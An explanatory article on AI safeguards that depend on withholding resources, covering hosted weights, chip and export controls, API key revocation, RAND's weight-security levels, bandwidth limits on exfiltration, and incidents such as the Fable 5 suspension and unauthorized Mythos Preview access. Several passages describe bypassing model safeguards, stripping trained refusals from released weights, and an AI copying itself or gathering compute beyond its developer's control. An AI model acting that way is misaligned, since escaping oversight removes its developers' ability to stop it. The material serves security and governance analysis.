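# Controls that rely on an AI needing something only its developer supplies

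## How withholding a resource is meant to stop an AI

Some safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a party that can withhold something an AI system, or the person using it, needs in order to act. This resource may be the file that contains the trained model, the chips that run it, an account with the company that hosts it, or a licence. Its holder may be a model developer, a cloud company, a chip designer or a government. Developers use such controls to enforce their terms of service. Since October 2022, the United States has also used them, through export controls on advanced chips, to slow AI development in China. Researchers have also proposed using them to stop an AI that acts without anyone's permission.

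In June 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, cut access for one of its customers, Windsurf, which sells a coding tool that passes users' requests to other companies' models. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic gave less than a week's notice before ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* reported that news had just emerged of a plan by OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, to buy Windsurf for $3 billion.

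The cutoff was partial and temporary. Anthropic stopped serving most requests from Windsurf's own account, and Windsurf removed direct access to the three models for free and trial users. Other companies that run Claude on their machines still sold Windsurf some capacity, though too little at such short notice to meet demand. Anyone with a personal Anthropic account could enter its key into Windsurf and keep working. Windsurf also lowered its price for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model it called "a strong alternative". By the middle of July, its paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

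### What a model needs in order to run

A trained model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. *Kimi K3*, published by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at any one step. Moonshot released the full set in July 2026 for anyone to download. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026), and fits on many external hard drives. But to run the model, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, and most people have no means of buying or housing that many.

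Chips need electricity, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the draw of a standard eight-chip system at 10.2 kilowatts. Sixty-four chips of that generation would therefore take about 82 kilowatts before cooling, or roughly what eighty American households use. Training a leading model takes far more. In early 2024 it already required tens of thousands of chips and up to dozens of megawatts. This difference matters a good deal to these controls because a holder of the resource who can easily spot a model being trained may completely miss one copy of it running.

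Most users have neither the weights nor the chips. They send requests to a hosted model, whose weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner, and get back only the answers. A program sends these requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. It identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that the server uses to identify which account to charge. The developer can cancel the key, which is called revocation. Because these users depend on the weights, the chips, the electricity and the account, the developer can end their access by withdrawing any one of them.

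### Need, sole supply and refusal

Any control of this kind rests on an argument with three premises:

1. *Need.* The AI or its user cannot act without the resource.
2. *Sole supply.* They can get it nowhere else.
3. *Refusal.* The holder notices in time, and is able and willing to cut the supply.

If all three premises hold, the AI or its user stops. But a strong premise does not make up for a weak one. In the Windsurf case, Refusal held about as well as it could, since Anthropic decided to cut the supply and did so within days. Sole supply was the weak premise because other companies were selling the same models.

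A much larger cut-off in June 2026 tested Refusal and Need. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for all customers and left its other models running. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had set a script to send Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so. The script got a reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time. At 6:59, about four hours and forty minutes after Anthropic received the order, it got an error message that recommended another Claude model.

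Anthropic, which held the resource, could cut the supply quickly but not selectively. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government's order but obeyed it, so the decision to withhold the resource was not made by the party that held it, as is often the case when a government is involved.

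The suspension met the condition of need less well. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model whose weights are public. These results deserve some caution because Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back. If they are right, the suspension took Fable 5 away from its users while the ability that had caused the alarm remained widely available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the two weeks had been spent working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

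Three things weaken such controls, each by undermining a premise they rely on. Sometimes someone other than the holder provides the resource or has left it within reach. Windsurf's other providers did this, as did users who brought their own keys. The need remains and the holder can still refuse, but the premise of Sole supply no longer holds.

A leak also weakens Sole supply, by an amount that depends on what leaked. If a stranger gets an API key, the developer can revoke it, so the control then depends on Refusal and on how soon the developer notices the leak. If a stranger gets the weights, the developer has nothing to revoke, because the file works without the developer's further cooperation.

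An AI doesn't need the withheld resource if a substitute is available. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives an early example. Microsoft researchers worried that the outputs of their chatbot, DialoGPT, were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code required to produce text from it. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it. Because the code was easy to replace, withholding it gave Microsoft very little control over what people did.

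Whether a substitute counts as a failure of Sole supply depends on how the resource is described. Someone who wants Fable 5 specifically needs Anthropic's permission, but someone who wants any model that can find certain software flaws can choose among suppliers. The narrow description is better because it identifies what the holder controls and leaves open whether anyone needs it. Whether anyone needs it also changes with time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight models, those with published weights, on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, if a developer withholds its best model today, others may be able to download a comparable one within a year.

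### Files, chips and the timing of supply

A holder's control of a resource depends first on whether other people can copy it. Weights and keys are information, so they can be copied. Sastry and colleagues describe what other researchers have named the "copy problem", in which anyone who has downloaded a file can reproduce it and pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Contracts, intellectual property law and criminal penalties offer some protection, but it is weaker across borders. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

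Chips and electricity, unlike a model's files, cannot be copied. A chip has finite capacity, and while one person is using it, another cannot. Whoever has the chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. If intruders get into a data centre's machines, the owner can remove them once they are detected, but nobody can revoke a thief's access to a stolen file. Chips are smuggled across borders despite export controls, but a smuggler who wants a thousand chips has to obtain and move every one of them, while someone with a single copy of a model can make a thousand more.

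Whether the resource is supplied once or continuously matters as much. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) compares selling a chip with renting out its computing power. After a chip has left the country, the exporter cannot take it back or control its use, and the buyer can combine it with others into a larger installation. A cloud company that rents out the same chip supplies computing power only while the customer is using it. The company can see how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, and it can shut off access at any time.

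Whether a supply is one-time or continuous depends on the arrangement, not the object. A chip is a one-time supply when the customer buys it and a continuous one when the customer rents it. Similarly, published weights are a one-time supply, while a hosted model with identical weights is a continuous one. The holder largely chooses between the two when it decides how to do business. With a one-time supply, Refusal is a single decision, made before anyone has seen what the recipient will do. With a continuous supply, the holder can watch what the recipient does and change its mind. Shevlane thought this a serious advantage, because developers are poor at predicting how people will use a technology and because the risk shifts as complementary technologies appear.

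Continuous supply works as a control only if someone is watching and has a reason to act. When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies had no obligation to verify their customers' identities before providing advanced computing power, and customers in China could lawfully rent chips that they could not lawfully buy. Egan and Heim recommended a rule modelled on banking, under which cloud companies would identify large customers and report or refuse dangerous ones. Some years later, as of July 2026, the export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), although the Commerce Department could impose restrictions as a condition of a chip export licence. Cloud companies can refuse service and usually have the information to decide when they should, but export law does not generally require them to use that information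 or refuse anyone.

### Whom the control is meant to stop

A customer is the easiest party to stop because it has a name, a contract and an account. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's API. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using its coding tool to test GPT-5, in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI said it had used the access for standard benchmarking and safety work, but did not dispute that Anthropic could end it.

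A developer cannot stop someone who has stolen a model's weights by cancelling an account, because the thief doesn't need one. Sastry and colleagues observe that such thieves may be criminal enterprises or hostile states, which are hard to monitor and less constrained by legal penalties. Control then requires either preventing the theft or withholding another resource that the thief still lacks, such as chips.

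A foreign state is harder to control this way because it can plan for years and pay for alternatives. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services partly because China might respond by focusing on its own capacity or finding access elsewhere. They argued that easy access makes AI companies more reliant on American chips and software and gives them less reason to develop replacements. If they are right, withholding a resource gradually reduces the Need for it. A government that relies on this kind of control therefore has to weigh what it gains from refusing now against having less leverage later. The argument is little help when the immediate danger is serious, because the government could preserve its leverage only by continuing to supply the resource.

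The party to be stopped may also be the AI itself. In a footnote, Egan and Heim give the example of a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They propose that cloud companies check that their customers are legitimate legal entities. Need looks very secure here, since software cannot run without hardware. Refusal also looks secure in the ordinary case, provided somebody notices, because the developer holds the weights and either owns or rents the chips. Sole supply is the doubtful premise. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools, works among other people's files, accounts and machines, and may find there the resources its developer would have refused it.

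### Refusals that travel with the weights

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. To the user of a hosted model, a trained refusal looks much like a withheld resource, because the request fails either way. Unlike a withheld resource, a trained refusal is stored in the model's weights. If the weights leave the developer's servers, the refusal goes with them, and whoever has them can train the model further. Shevlane pointed out that a user with a full copy can remove safety features this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

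Fable 5 had protections both inside and outside its weights. Anthropic had trained the model to decline some requests, and those trained refusals are part of the weights. Anthropic also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each exchange and block the ones that look harmful, and analysed patterns of use afterwards to find abuse. The classifiers and the analysis work only on requests that pass through Anthropic's systems, so a person running a private copy of the weights would face neither. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which shows how separable the safeguards are from the model.

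Anthropic was also able to repair Fable 5 within weeks because the model is hosted. It trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Every user got the repair at once. A developer that has published its weights can publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

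One advantage of trained refusals is that they can distinguish between requests. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack but still correct the same person's essay, while cancelling the person's account stops both. Withholding a resource is less selective, but it does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

### Where the idea comes from

People have long restricted access to hazardous tools. One of Shevlane's examples is that laboratories that synthesise DNA to order screen the orders they receive. His 2022 chapter introduced the name "structured access" for the equivalent practice in AI. Until then the debate had mostly been about which models and papers developers should publish and which they should keep secret. Shevlane argued that this framing could not succeed for a technology with both good and bad uses, because instructions and code are "how to" information. Anyone who has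 enough of it to use the technology at all can use it for any purpose.

His solution was for developers to let people use a model without giving them the model file, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping those limits by changing the model or building another like it. His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through an interface that OpenAI monitored. He also considered controls for software on the customer's own machine, including licence keys that expire, but judged them less secure.

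Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He added that giving everyone a copy of the technology lets each person use it but gives nobody a say over how others use it, so it does not distribute power in the relevant sense. The first reply depends on governments making good rules. When the American government intervened over Fable 5, its letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic, which says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, complained that the process was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

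Two years after Shevlane, Sastry and colleagues made the corresponding case for chips, under the name of compute governance ("compute" being computing power). They argued that chips are detectable, because large installations fill buildings and draw conspicuous amounts of electricity; excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others off it; and quantifiable, because one can count chips and measure their performance. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. One company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual AI chips. They rated compute against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished model:

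| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements, not measurements, and Sastry and colleagues qualify them. An operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding it would not reveal which models are running there. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware a given ability requires, and some dangerous specialised models may never require much.

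The case for controlling chips is also much stronger for training a model than for running one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a finished model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, which roughly matches Moonshot's recommendation for Kimi K3 two years later. An installation that small would not be identifiable in a satellite image. They conclude that it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a given model, whether the model was stolen or published. A government that controls chips may therefore be able to stop an adversary from training a leading model but not from running one that someone else has trained.

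## Model weights kept on the developer's servers

If chip controls cannot stop someone from running a finished model, the developer can instead keep the model's weights from them. Developers of the leading closed models do this by running the models on servers they control and selling only the outputs. As long as nobody else has the weights, the developer can stop supplying outputs at any time.

### What hosting lets a developer do

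A hosted model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can record what users ask, block some requests, replace the model overnight, and slow down a heavy user or cut that user off. Anthropic (2026) describes plans for this blocking that date from October 2024. Staff first decide how much freedom a customer gets, and trusted partners may get more. Classifiers then screen the request, and the answer as the model writes it, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete. Afterwards, a small model can scan the exchanges and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff retrain the classifiers when someone finds a way past them. A developer can also offer the same weights on different terms to different people, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

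Hosting makes these controls possible, but the developer still has to apply them. Anthropic promises many customers that it will keep no record of their requests. The company concedes in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its earlier safety targets, that extending this promise to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Its after-the-fact monitoring also still does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that went through Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

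Hosting also doesn't keep a model's outputs on the developer's servers, because the developer sells them to users. Distillation uses those outputs to copy some of the model's capabilities without access to its weights. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this to American models on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported.

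### What one copy changes

The weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND, an American research organisation, gives figures for both costs in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Besides computing power, a thief needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), and RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights.

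Once a stolen copy is running on somebody else's chips, the developer can no longer update it or log, filter, slow or stop its use, and can't revoke the weights like a leaked key. Even if the police find the thief and wipe the disks, nobody can be sure they erased every copy. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place and keeps working.

The developer still has some advantages after a theft. The stolen copy gets no further updates, the thief has to find chips to run it on, and the developer keeps control of its next model unless that is stolen too. But the developer permanently loses control over the stolen model. How much that matters depends on how dangerous the model is and how soon better ones become available to everybody.

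### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report remains the framework that developers and their critics use when they argue about weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They then listed 38 ways in which someone might steal weights, which they call attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories:

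- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means working through people

RAND looked for real cases of each method on its list being used against any kind of digital system, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

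RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, each able to do everything that the class below it can. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class, and listed the measures that a developer would probably need:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
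| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, tracking of every copy, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
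| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Under RAND's cautiously worded definitions, a system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attackers in question, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve with what was then available.

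The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most because it separates defence against criminals from defence against states. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within the reach of a capable government. A developer at level 3 may have no defence against these eight, and strengthening its existing measures would not provide one. RAND similarly notes that excellent protection against malicious code does not help against a bribed employee, so a developer is about as secure as its protection in the weakest of the nine categories.

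Assigning a company a level takes judgement, and RAND warns that deciding which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and controversial. It says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts agreed closely on levels 1 and 2 and much less on the rest. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, a limit others called unnecessary or unworkable.

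RAND wrote its lists for the developer, but other parties often have access to the machines too. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay critical of the company, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that store them. This seems logically right, whether or not the accusation in the title is. A hosted model may therefore have two holders, and a user who trusts the developer is also trusting the cloud company.

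### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed. In May 2025 Anthropic said it takes advantage of this by limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and that it can block unusual traffic that may be a theft in progress. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before somebody noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the system.

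The time needed to copy a model's weights off the developer's servers is the file's size divided by the rate at which data can flow out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second, a little over a day at ten megabytes a second, and almost four months at a tenth of a megabyte a second. The published file of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take 18 days at one megabyte a second.

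Text takes up far less space than model weights. At about six bytes per English word, one megabyte a second is enough for more than 160,000 words a second. A limit that would make stealing the weights take days may therefore leave plenty of capacity for a model to answer questions. RAND found its experts in "heated debate" over such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both may be right about different systems, since a machine that only sends text to customers needs little outgoing capacity, while researchers who move large files between machines all day need a great deal.

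The limit is also useless unless someone is watching for intrusions. Eleven days is a long time for an alert security team, but RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. And because the limit applies only to network traffic, it leaves attacks that use physical access or human intelligence largely to other defences.

An advantage of the method is that it slows down anyone moving the file by the same amount, whether a foreign hacker, a dishonest employee or an AI model trying to copy itself. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. The method is well suited to this because it works the same way whatever the motive.

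### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A competitor who fails to steal a model may still steal the knowledge of how to build one. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND framework to this knowledge, which they define as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. As one measure of its value, they report that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. This is equivalent to roughly tripling a developer's computing power each year.

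They count 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. To protect its insights, a developer must first secure the underlying weights to an appropriate level, partly because anyone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. It must also protect the code, documents and messages that contain the insights, and guard against leaks by the many employees who know them. An insight is often short enough to explain in a conversation, and limiting outgoing data cannot stop the theft of a secret that fits in a few lines of code.

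The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated methods that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each employee knows only part of the whole. This hinders research, because researchers work by talking to one another. At the top two levels, a developer might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, and might need the government's help to vet them.

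Stealing insights also harms the developer differently from stealing weights. A thief who takes only insights still has no copy of the developer's model and must find the data and chips to train one, but can build a substitute sooner. In the terms used earlier, this theft gradually reduces everyone else's Need for what the developer supplies, whereas the theft of weights destroys the developer's Sole supply at once.

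### What developers promise and what outsiders estimate

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its current weight protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it said were meant to keep weights from non-state attackers. They include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The same month, Anthropic amended its policy so that the protections did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state.

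Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large teams of AI researchers. It says it cannot commit to this recommendation unilaterally because, if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

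That is a real retreat from Anthropic's first policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The argument about competitors is a reasonable one for a company to make about pausing. It is less persuasive about securing weights, because a developer does not make the world more dangerous by protecting its own weights better, though doing so costs money and slows the developer down.

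The company's timetable is tight by its own account. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, one of the points at which it recommends level 4. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but adds that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

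Outsiders place the leading developers at about level 3 or a little below. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of around 40 people trying to make level 5 possible for American developers, estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She thought a few might have begun on level 4 and some were much further behind. This was her own estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels.

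On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on newer security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at that level. Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story.

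The objection is fair, because someone who has not seen a company's defences can easily miss some of them. But it matters less because Anthropic and its critics agree on the main point. Faisal writes that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer's security was good enough in this respect.

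If both outside estimates are about right, the leading developers moved by less than one level in eighteen months. They may still have strengthened their defences. RAND defines each level by the attackers a developer can withstand, so a developer whose defences stayed the same would slowly move down the scale as attackers improved. For example, days before Thiergart spoke, somebody had used an OpenAI model to find an unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system that most servers run.

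### Known leaks, and the silence since

By RAND's count, the weights of a leading model had leaked at least once by 2024, and arguably twice. The weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving them to researchers who applied for access. A model made by Mistral, a French developer, appeared online in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither company regained control of its model.

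In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders. The leaks are therefore good evidence that a file does not stay secret once many outsiders have it, but poor evidence about how well developers guard weights they don't share.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest recorded case is a less serious failure at Anthropic, where a few contractors misused an API key to access Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they took no weights.

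This silence is more reassuring about some kinds of theft than others. If someone had posted a leading model's weights for anyone to download, as happened with LLaMA, people would have known within days, so this almost certainly has not happened. But a state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never find out. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

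The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such a theft has happened, and a one in ten chance that the public would have heard about it if it had. Having heard nothing, they should lower the 20% to about 18%. Better reporting rules would help somewhat, though developers can report only the thefts they detect. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) lists the unauthorised removal of a model's weights among the "critical safety incidents" it defines.

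### If the highest level is out of reach

Some people conclude from this that trying to secure weights is futile. They argue that if a determined state can break into any system, it will get the weights even from a developer that spends heavily on security and gives up much of its speed.

The usual reply is that delaying an escape or making theft more expensive is worthwhile in itself. Thiergart accepts that no containment would hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but thinks strong containment would allow time to find better solutions. She also argues that developers can at least make attacks by human thieves much more expensive.

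Delaying theft helps because stolen weights become less valuable over time. If the best openly published models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, a thief who needs a year to steal a model gets little more than a free download would offer. Delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic started a project to secure critical software against the kind of hacking the model was especially good at. If someone had stolen the weights that month, attackers could have started using the model at the same time as defenders.

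The expense of an attack deters states less than its total cost suggests. RAND points out that states build their tools once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than that total. However, even the most capable states carry out only a few top-priority operations. To attack a developer at level 4, a state must use one of these operations on it instead of on some other target, and most of the world's attackers cannot carry out such operations at all.

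Thiergart argues that a model's weights are worth guarding even if the public will be able to download an equivalent for free within a year, because of the risk of sabotage. An intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to alter them, and a developer in a close race might not recover in time. Because of this risk, Anthropic had built a prototype by October 2026 that checks whether the answers it sends out come from a specific set of weights. Every benefit of hosting depends on the weights being intact, since a developer that logs and filters a model somebody else has tampered with no longer controls it.

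The hardest problem with level 5 is that it conflicts with hosting. RAND would keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers, and the control depends on those copies. RAND recommended developing special hardware to protect them. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a developer at level 5 could still serve users at all. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, and said it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

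## Accounts and API keys

A developer that keeps its model's weights private still has to let customers use the model, so it issues credentials to tell them apart from everyone else. A credential is anything a computer system accepts as grounds for letting someone in, such as a password or an API key. The holder of this control is whoever issues the credential and can cancel it, usually the developer or a cloud company that sells access to the model.

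### How a server handles a request

When a program sends a request to a hosted model, the server typically goes through five steps:

1. *The program presents its key.* It sends the key along with the user's text and the name of the model it wants.
2. *The server looks up the account.* It searches its records for the key and finds the customer it belongs to. If the key is unknown or revoked, the program gets an error message.
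3. *The server checks permissions and limits.* The account may have no right to use that model, may have run out of credit, or may have sent too many requests in the past minute.
4. *The model computes the answer.* Only now do the expensive chips do any work.
5. *The server logs the use.* It records which key used which model, when and how much, and charges the account.

The developer's terms determine whether it also keeps the text of the exchange. For Fable 5, Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and said the change had hurt it with customers.

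Revocation works at the second step. Once the developer marks a key as cancelled, later requests that use it fail, wherever they come from. The developer doesn't need the key holder's cooperation.

API keys are long and random, so a thief can't realistically guess one and has to get it from somebody who already has it. A string of 32 random letters and digits, counting upper and lower case separately, has about 2 × 10^57 possible values.

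But a key proves only that the sender has the key. It doesn't show whether the request came from the customer, a colleague, a thief, or an AI agent that found the key in a file. Much ordinary business relies on servers accepting a key regardless of who or what sends it. Windsurf's users, for example, wanted Anthropic's servers to accept their keys from Windsurf, a program that Anthropic had not written.

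### Finding out who the customer is

A developer has to check separately to learn who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that the company is introducing for a few uses. An individual presents a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic's updated privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, also covers templates of facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

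These checks make it harder to open accounts under false names, and they give the developer a real person to bar. They also require users to hand over sensitive data, which somebody then has to protect. A check establishes only who passed it on a particular day. If that person later lends or loses a key, the server will still attribute requests made with it to them.

Anthropic's terms have long excluded certain countries, including China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that firms from those countries kept getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 the company therefore extended the ban to companies controlled from excluded countries, wherever they operate. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 50% ownership, direct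 or indirect. Anthropic now has to know who owns a customer as well as where the customer is, which may mean tracing ownership through company registers in several countries.

The June 2026 order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on nationality and covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Current identity checks would have helped only partly, since a driving licence usually doesn't state its holder's nationality. According to a letter from five senators dated 3 August (US Senate, 2026), a defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls entirely four days later. Those partners were American organisations that Anthropic already knew by name, which presumably made them easier to readmit than anonymous members of the public.

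Access tiers, such as the one separating Mythos 5's trusted partners from Fable 5's users, depend on the same knowledge. The server enforces them at the third step. Ordinary customers' keys do not give access to the restricted model, no matter how many of them a thief collects.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure of an access tier began on 7 April 2026, the day the tier opened. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that day, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic feared severe consequences for public safety and national security if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely, so it restricted the model to Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations to use it for defence. The partners included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic later put their number at roughly 50.

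A handful of people in a private online forum also gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and an anonymous source. The group said it had had access since 7 April, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Its members belonged to a channel on Discord, a chat service, that looks for information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

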